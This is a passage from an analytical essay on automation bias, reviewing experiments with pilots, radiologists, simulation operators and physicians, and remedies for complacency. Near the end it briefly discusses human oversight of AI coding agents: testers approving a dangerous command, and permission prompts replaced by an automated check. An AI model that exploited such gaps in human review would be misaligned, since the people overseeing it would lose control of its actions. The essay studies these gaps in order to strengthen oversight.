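Professional pilots also follow bad advice, although they have more training and usually more at stake. Mosier and colleagues had pilots of highly automated airliners fly a simulator. On a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the crew-alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire, according to Aviation Today. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire.

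Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. But on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

The pilots therefore knew the right rule but didn't apply it. This resembles Langer's mindlessness, but training and urgency could also explain the difference between their answers and their actions, even if their suspicion of the warning system was normal. Pilots practise responding quickly to fire warnings, and a large airliner can fly safely with one engine off, so shutting down a healthy engine is usually a much less serious mistake than letting a burning one run. The questionnaire asked for a calm judgement after the danger had passed.

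No one flew this scenario without the alerting system, but an earlier engine-fire simulation compared crews with and without automated advice. An electronic checklist that sensed the state of the aircraft wrongly advised crews to shut down an engine. Aviation Today reports that 75% of crews with this checklist shut one down, compared with 25% of those with a paper checklist. About a third of the errors made with the electronic checklist might therefore have happened without it.

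Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001), as summarized by Manzey and colleagues, likewise compared pilots with and without a decision aid, in a simulation of in-flight icing. Pilots with the aid made better decisions when it was right but did worse than unaided pilots when it was wrong, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong information did more damage when the aid also recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was. Pilots given only a diagnosis still had to work out a response, and may have noticed while doing so that something didn't fit.

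Responsibility seems to matter to pilots as well. Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this link after the fact, and it might not be causal, because conscientious pilots might both feel accountable and check their instruments.

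The pilots' memories were also unreliable. When they described how they reached their decisions, some "remembered" seeing confirming signs that had not been there. A crew could therefore sincerely but wrongly tell an investigator that they had checked the other instruments.

### Cancers that the computer didn't mark

In the simulators, a correct instrument was always in view, but someone reading a mammogram (a breast X-ray) has no such instrument. Even when software marks suspicious areas, the reader still has to decide from the same ambiguous image whether to call the patient back for more tests.

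*Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) studied how mammogram readers respond when detection software is wrong. Twenty readers examined 60 sets of mammograms, half of which showed cancer, with the software's marks. The researchers had chosen the sets so that the software was wrong about half of the cancers. Nineteen other readers later examined the same mammograms without the software. When the software left a cancer unmarked, readers who used it recalled the patient 21% of the time, compared with 46% for those who worked without it.

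Readers who used the software missed 79% of these cancers. That figure alone would greatly overstate the software's harm, because unaided readers also missed most of them. The difference of 25 percentage points between the two groups is the better measure. Some of that difference could reflect the readers themselves, because the two conditions involved different people at different times, and the researchers had not assigned them at random.

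If the difference is real, the readers were not necessarily careless. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks a shadow has a 10% chance of being cancer, and that the software normally marks 90% of cancers and 30% of harmless shadows. If the software leaves the shadow unmarked, the odds of cancer should fall from 1:9 to 1:63, a probability of about 1.6%. A reader who then clears the patient is relying on the software as its usual performance warrants. This reasoning failed in the experiment because the researchers had selected an unusually large share of cancers that the software missed, and the readers had no way to know how misleading an unmarked image had become.

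Deferring to software that is usually right is not complacency, even when it leads to a missed cancer. To show complacency, researchers would need evidence that readers searched less thoroughly in areas the software had not marked. A drop in recall decisions is not enough, because a reader might never have looked at a shadow, or might have looked, had doubts, and deferred to the software.

### Looking without noticing

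Manzey and colleagues could separate these possibilities in the simulated space capsule because their computer recorded which readings each student opened. The experiment described earlier, with five or 20 correct diagnoses, was the second in their paper. In the first, 56 engineering students who had passed a test on the system diagnosed faults over two days. Fourteen worked entirely by hand, and the others had one of three aids. One aid only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the repairs, and the third carried out the repairs once the student approved. The researchers explicitly warned the students with aids to check each diagnosis.

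The aids raised the share of faults that students diagnosed correctly from about 91% to nearly 100%. After 18 correct diagnoses, each aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted it. Only one of the 14 students working by hand misdiagnosed the same fault, so it was not a difficult case. The number of students who accepted the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly with how much the aid automated, although with 14 students per aid only a very large difference would have shown up.

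Surprisingly, 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. The other seven had left out at least one.

Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis took longer over each reading than they had before, apparently because they noticed that something didn't fit and stopped to think. Those who accepted it took no longer than they had with correct diagnoses. This suggests that they missed the contradiction, since they would probably have slowed down too if they had seen it and then decided to believe the aid. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see something they are looking straight at because their attention is elsewhere.

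This would also explain why, in the second experiment, most of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis after a full check could not report the readings correctly. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling what they had seen. Only one student in the experiment knew that the readings contradicted the aid and still followed the aid, and he couldn't give a clear reason.

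The recall test is less conclusive than it looks. A student who spots a contradiction has good reason to remember it, but one who misses it may forget the number within seconds and then guess that it was normal. The airline pilots' false memories show how readily people fill such gaps. Still, the answers and the unchanged reading times together make it unlikely that many students consciously overruled the evidence.

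This is the result that best fits Langer's description of people who act carefully on an assumption they don't question. The students carried out the whole procedure and took its outcome for granted.

Before the wrong diagnosis, students who would accept it spent just as long on each reading as students who would reject it. This complicates any account based on a lasting attitude, because students whose low suspicion made them skim should have been quicker all along. Possibly everyone was skimming by then, and a few lucky glances separated the two groups. An experiment with only one wrong diagnosis can't show whether a student who accepted it was generally careless or had a momentary lapse.

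In other experiments, most errors followed from incomplete checks. In another study from the same Berlin laboratory, 32 students used the capsule simulation both by day and at night after more than 20 hours awake. Sixteen of them met the first wrong diagnosis by day, and seven accepted it. Those seven had opened an average of 62% of the readings needed to check it, while the nine who rejected it had opened all of them.

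At night, only one of 16 students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. The students also checked more when they were tired, opening 97% of the necessary readings compared with 92% by day, and rated the work as more effortful. The aid had not changed, so they had no new reason to suspect it. They may have checked its diagnosis more because they no longer trusted their own alertness. A low checking rate can therefore reflect people's confidence in themselves as well as in the machine.

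### Wrong advice from current AI

Language models give wrong answers in fluent prose, often with reasons, which makes their errors harder to spot than a false warning light. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested how physicians respond to such errors. The study randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o available, but one group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically.

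Physicians who received advice containing errors scored 73% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 85%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 21. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, it was about 28 points on each.

This is a large effect, but the comparison group received correct advice rather than none. A physician who recognized every error and ignored the model might still have scored lower than colleagues who had the help of a correct answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than they would have done alone, a comparison that the studies of Skitka's students and the mammogram readers do allow.

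Diagnostic scores also don't measure whether the physicians checked the model's answers. The physicians could choose whether to use the model, and they could look things up elsewhere. Some may have accepted a diagnosis to save time, and others may have compared it with the case and found it convincing. Even a suspicious physician may be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one if they don't know the disease. GPT-4o is also no longer a current model. Newer models presumably make fewer mistakes of the kind the researchers inserted, but that affects how often physicians see a wrong answer more than how they respond to it.

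Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating deference in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 trained pathology specialists to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with advice from an AI. The advice improved the estimates overall. The rate of automation bias, meaning a correct first estimate that wrong advice overturned, was 7%.

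These specialists made their own estimates before they saw the AI's advice, so they had not used it to avoid looking at the image. When they changed a correct estimate, they were more likely deferring to the AI as a better judge or doubting their own eye. That may be why the rate was so much lower than in experiments where the aid's answer comes first. But estimating a percentage by eye is too different from finding a contradiction in a set of instruments for a comparison of the rates to confirm this. If the specialists had mainly been saving effort, one would expect time pressure to make them overturn correct estimates more often. It did not, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

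Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments who gave up a correct answer after a conversation were not necessarily careless either, since the model's arguments were much of the reason they changed their answers. Someone who thinks about an argument, finds it convincing and reaches the wrong conclusion is not showing low suspicion in any ordinary sense.

For programmers, the nearest equivalent is Anthropic's test in which few testers refused a dangerous command. In that test, the low refusal rate probably does reflect inattention, because testers were given no persuasive case for running the command. But the test recorded only whether people approved the command, not whether they had read it.

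## What restores suspicion once it has fallen

If an attitude toward automation has hardened, ordinary evidence shouldn't change it, so remedies for complacency also test the idea of premature cognitive commitment. The results mostly count against a strong version of the idea, because a single automation failure can make people much more watchful. Warnings and extra practice have much less effect. Other remedies, such as holding people accountable for their accuracy, may make them check more without making them more suspicious.

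### Trust after a fault

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes an experiment that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it to automation. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust out of ten after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

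In the dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) found that the damage to trust outlasted the fault and spread over several trials. In Lee and Moray's model, trust after each trial depends on trust after the previous one, on the plant's output, and on whether a fault occurred. If, for illustration, a fault lowered someone's trust by three points and 80% of the shortfall carried over from each trial to the next, trust would still be about one point low after five good trials (3 × 0.8⁵).

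Trust can recover slowly after a failure simply because people count successes and failures, so slow recovery doesn't necessarily mean that distrust has hardened. Someone who thinks an aid is right 95% of the time expects 19 successes for every failure. After an extra failure, they need 19 extra successes to get back to 95%. If they had started at 99%, they would need 99 to get back to that level.

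Manzey and colleagues estimated that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early wrong diagnosis in the space-capsule simulation. Counting predicts a similar number for someone who starts with an estimate of 95%, but the match may be a coincidence because the students rated their trust rather than estimating a percentage. Counting also doesn't explain why these students kept checking nearly everything after much of their trust had returned.

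Yang and colleagues studied trust in an aid that failed more often, giving correct recommendations 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They asked 75 people to pick out pictures they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials, participants chose a picture, saw the aid's recommendation, gave a final answer, learned whether it was correct and then rated their trust in the aid. Wrong recommendations lowered trust more than right ones raised it, and they lowered it more when the participant's final answer was also wrong.

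A failure that someone catches is as good evidence about the aid as one that leads to a mistake, but it seems to reduce trust less. This could be a problem in real work, where supervisors catch most failures in time. The operator in the Tempe crash had easily taken over from the Uber system 19 minutes earlier.

Neither experiment suggests that people's trust resists evidence, though rating it after every trial may have kept their opinions from hardening.

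Lee also found that operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it, so a loss of trust probably does lead to more checking. But the evidence from simulated pasteurizers needs some caution. FORRT's replication database entry *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* lists a failed attempt in 2021 to reproduce a related study that Muir and Moray published in 1996.

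### Meeting failures during training

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether people become less complacent if they see automation fail before they start work. Twenty-four people learned to run the space-capsule simulation with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail, and half also received wrong diagnoses during training. The researchers then compared the readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis with those a full check required.

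People who had experienced failures in training checked significantly more, but the training didn't end complacency. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of the participants, or only about five people, followed it, and they tended to have checked less thoroughly. If there were 12 people in each group, the difference in errors would have been statistically significant only if all five had been in the same group. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that experiencing failures affects checking than that it prevents errors.

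The study also tests preventing complacency more than reversing it, because the failures came during training, before people had much chance to form a favourable opinion of the aid. Langer thinks preventing a mindless attitude is easier than undoing one, so this result doesn't conflict with her theory.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a companion study from the same year, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey come closer to testing a way to restore suspicion. They again warned everyone, but this time the aid's failures in training were missed alarms. For one group of engineering students, the aid stayed silent during two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected. The other group saw the aid detect all ten.

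In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. The researchers analysed the results of 23 students.

| | Warned only | Warned and met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute in the two minutes before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to catch the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18% |
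| Failed to catch the second missed fault in time | 22% | 18% |

The group that had only received a warning saw the aid catch 19 faults in a row before the first missed alarm. At the second missed alarm, they did about as well as the students who had met failures in training, which suggests that the aid's long record of success had not fixed their attitude. The groups were small, since the percentages seem to come from about ten people in each, but the change was very large. The second fault probably wasn't just easier to notice, because the other group did equally well on both.

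A first-failure effect occurs when people cope worse with an aid's first failure than with later ones. The evidence for it is mixed. Rovira and colleagues found the effect in a 2007 study of command-and-control decisions, but Wickens and colleagues had found none in 2000. The companion study supports it, although students who had already met missed alarms in training did not show it in the main session. This might be one reason results differ, since an experiment could miss the effect if its participants have seen the automation fail during practice.

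The students who had met missed alarms in training watched the system more closely while the aid was silent, but they did not check its diagnoses more carefully. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings. At the fourteenth fault, 74% of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis, although the aid had just missed a fault altogether. Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had reported the reverse in 2006. In their study, people who received wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more but did not monitor more closely while the aid was silent.

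Muir and Moray had concluded that distrust spreads from one function of a system to another. These two experiments suggest that it often doesn't, although Bahner and colleagues had so few people in each group that they could have missed a moderate effect. Judging functions separately can be sensible, since an aid can have a good diagnostic function and a poor alarm. But "low suspicion toward the automation" may then be too broad a description, because a person may have a settled opinion about one function of a device and an open mind about another. Training would then have to include failures of both.

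### Practice, warnings and accountability

Extra practice with automation does little to reduce complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice can't overcome it and that experts show it as well as beginners. Singh, Tiwari and Singh compared 30 and 60 minutes of training with the automation and reported no benefit from the longer training. Few theories would have predicted a benefit, because if the automation performs as it did before, another half-hour gives people no new reason to doubt it, and premature commitment would make them doubt it less.

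The 2010 review also concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This seems about right for instructions. Bahner and colleagues told every student that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check the system, yet most of those who had not experienced a failure didn't catch the first fault it missed in time. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, many students accepted a wrong diagnosis despite an explicit warning to check. However, neither experiment had a group that received no warning, so the warnings may have helped a little.

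Manzey and colleagues suggested in 2012 that direct experience of automation failures may be an effective countermeasure to complacency. Their results support training in which people see the automation fail better than they support giving up on training altogether.

The different effects of a warning and a failure are hard to explain if people simply update their estimate of reliability. The warning that "the aid may fail" is informative, and the students presumably believed it. They may have accepted it as a fact about the aid in general without applying it to the diagnosis in front of them, much as the airline pilots knew that a fire message alone wasn't enough and shut down the engine anyway. But the warning also gives no failure rate, so a student who hears it and then sees 19 successes could reasonably conclude that the aid fails very rarely.

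Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students showed less automation bias when researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A similar attempt with airline pilots had no significant effect. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instructions may add little to the responsibility they feel.

Accountability could make people check more without restoring any suspicion. A student who expects to justify each decision faces worse consequences for an error, and so has more reason to check, even if they think a failure is no more likely than before. The researchers could have tested whether suspicion also changed by asking both groups how often they thought the aid was wrong. If accountable students checked more but gave the same answer as the other group, accountability would have changed their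 incentives but not their opinion of the automation.

### Returning a task to manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tried a different remedy in 1996. Automation monitored the gauges in the task battery except for ten minutes partway through the experiment, when participants monitored them by hand. Participants had caught few of the automation's failures before those ten minutes, and they caught significantly more afterwards. Researchers call this method adaptive task allocation because the division of work between person and machine changes during use.

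It isn't clear why it worked. Participants practised spotting shifted pointers and were reminded how often malfunctions occur. Doing the job by hand may also have interrupted a routine, and Langer considers routine one of the conditions for mindlessness. The improvement therefore fits her theory, but it would also fit a theory in which attitudes play no part and people just get better at reading gauges. To separate these explanations, some participants could practise on recorded gauges that they knew were unrelated to the automation.

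In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tested whether switching a task between manual and automatic control works better when the switches respond to the operator's state of mind. Forty students monitored an automated system and managed resources while a third task, steering, switched between the two modes. For half of them, the switches depended on how engaged the student was, which a computer estimated every two seconds by comparing faster brain waves with slower ones. Each of the other students received the same schedule of switches as a student in the first group, whatever their own brain activity.

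The two groups' performance did not differ significantly. Both had the same switches, so timing them by brain activity brought no clear benefit, but the comparison does not test whether switching itself helps. The task that switched between person and automation was also steering, whereas the task people tend to neglect is monitoring. Students who scored high on complacency potential were more aware of the situation when the switches followed their own brain activity. This is encouraging because they might need help most, but their monitoring did not detectably improve.

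In a second experiment, students could press a button to automate the steering for ten seconds at a time. They managed resources worse and reported a higher workload than students who got the same periods of automation without having to request them. Deciding when to use automation is itself a task, and it competes for attention with the monitoring the researchers hoped to improve.

### Teaching that a thing "could be" something

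Langer's remedy is to present information conditionally when people first encounter it. Telling them what an object could be, instead of what it is, gives them a reason to consider alternatives.

Langer and Alison Piper tested this in 1987 by describing objects to people, including a dog's rubber chew toy, either conditionally or unconditionally. According to *being mindful while you work*, an article in the workplace-safety magazine ISHN, participants started filling in forms, and the experimenter then announced that the instructions had been wrong and that there were no spare copies. Several people, all of whom had heard the conditional description, suggested using the chew toy as an eraser.

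The experiment is a better test of first encounters than most studies of automation, because only the introduction differed. But it measured whether people thought of a new use for a toy, which isn't the same as noticing that something has gone wrong. Hearing "could be" may also have suggested that the researchers were interested in unusual uses. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication or directly tested conditional wording as a way of introducing people to automation.

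Such a test would be easy to run in the space-capsule simulation. Half the participants would learn that the aid "shows the cause of the fault", and the other half that it "shows what could be the cause". Everything else would stay the same, including any warning about reliability. If the second group opened more of the necessary readings and kept doing so after many correct diagnoses, the result would be the most direct support yet for applying Langer's theory to automation. If the groups behaved alike, the wording of an introduction would probably matter less than what people see the aid do.

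The warnings in earlier experiments differed somewhat from the conditional introduction Langer suggested. "This aid may fail" is an unconditional statement about the aid, and each diagnosis still appeared as a plain fact. *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* examined something closer to Langer's suggestion, showing drivers when the automation is uncertain so that they don't come to believe it is infallible. Because this reminder comes during use, it could help even drivers who have already formed a firm opinion, whereas Langer's remedy has to come before that opinion forms.

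### Making people check AI output

Language models could word their doubtful answers conditionally only if they could tell which answers were doubtful. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that displaying uncertainty affects how much people rely on an answer. It also notes that language models tend to sound confident and can't reliably express uncertainty. If a model expresses doubt about its good answers and none about some of its bad ones, users who follow these signals will check the wrong answers.

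An interface can also vary its explanations, showing alternative answers when the model's confidence is low and explaining only the leading answer when it is high. This saves the user's effort for doubtful cases, but it offers no protection when the model is wrong with high confidence. Designers can also add friction, such as an extra step before a user can accept an answer. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people may accept output without checking it because a task requires more time or thought than they have. An extra step doesn't give them either, so it helps most when someone could easily have checked but didn't think to.

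Feedback about past answers has stronger evidence behind it, although it can also increase overreliance. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback made people much less likely to follow a model that had always been wrong. But in the third experiment, it made them more likely to give up a correct answer when the model had been right four times in a row. Feedback brings people's trust closer to the model's record, but it does not prepare them for the first error of a model with a good record, which is when complacency matters most.

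Any method that makes people check more also takes time and leads them to reject some good advice. The table shows how these drawbacks depend on the model's accuracy. In this made-up example, a user spends three minutes checking each of 100 answers, recognizes 80% of the wrong ones, and rejects 5% of the right ones.

| Share of answers that are right | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Checking time per wrong answer caught |
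|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 3.8 | 15 minutes |
| 95% | 4 | 4.8 | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 99% | 0.8 | 5.0 | 6 hours 15 minutes |

With the most accurate model, this user rejects about six good answers for every error they catch. That could be worthwhile if the error would have deleted a company's database and the good answers are easy to recover, but it wouldn't be for routine work. If an experiment counted only how many wrong answers people reject, the intervention would look equally successful in all three rows.

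People might check automation more carefully if they are asked to check it less often. Anthropic's decision to replace most of Claude Code's permission prompts with an automated check could have this effect, since a user who sees three prompts a day may read each one more closely than a user who sees fifty. But the user then depends on a second automated system to select which commands they review, and will rarely see the ones that system wrongly allows.
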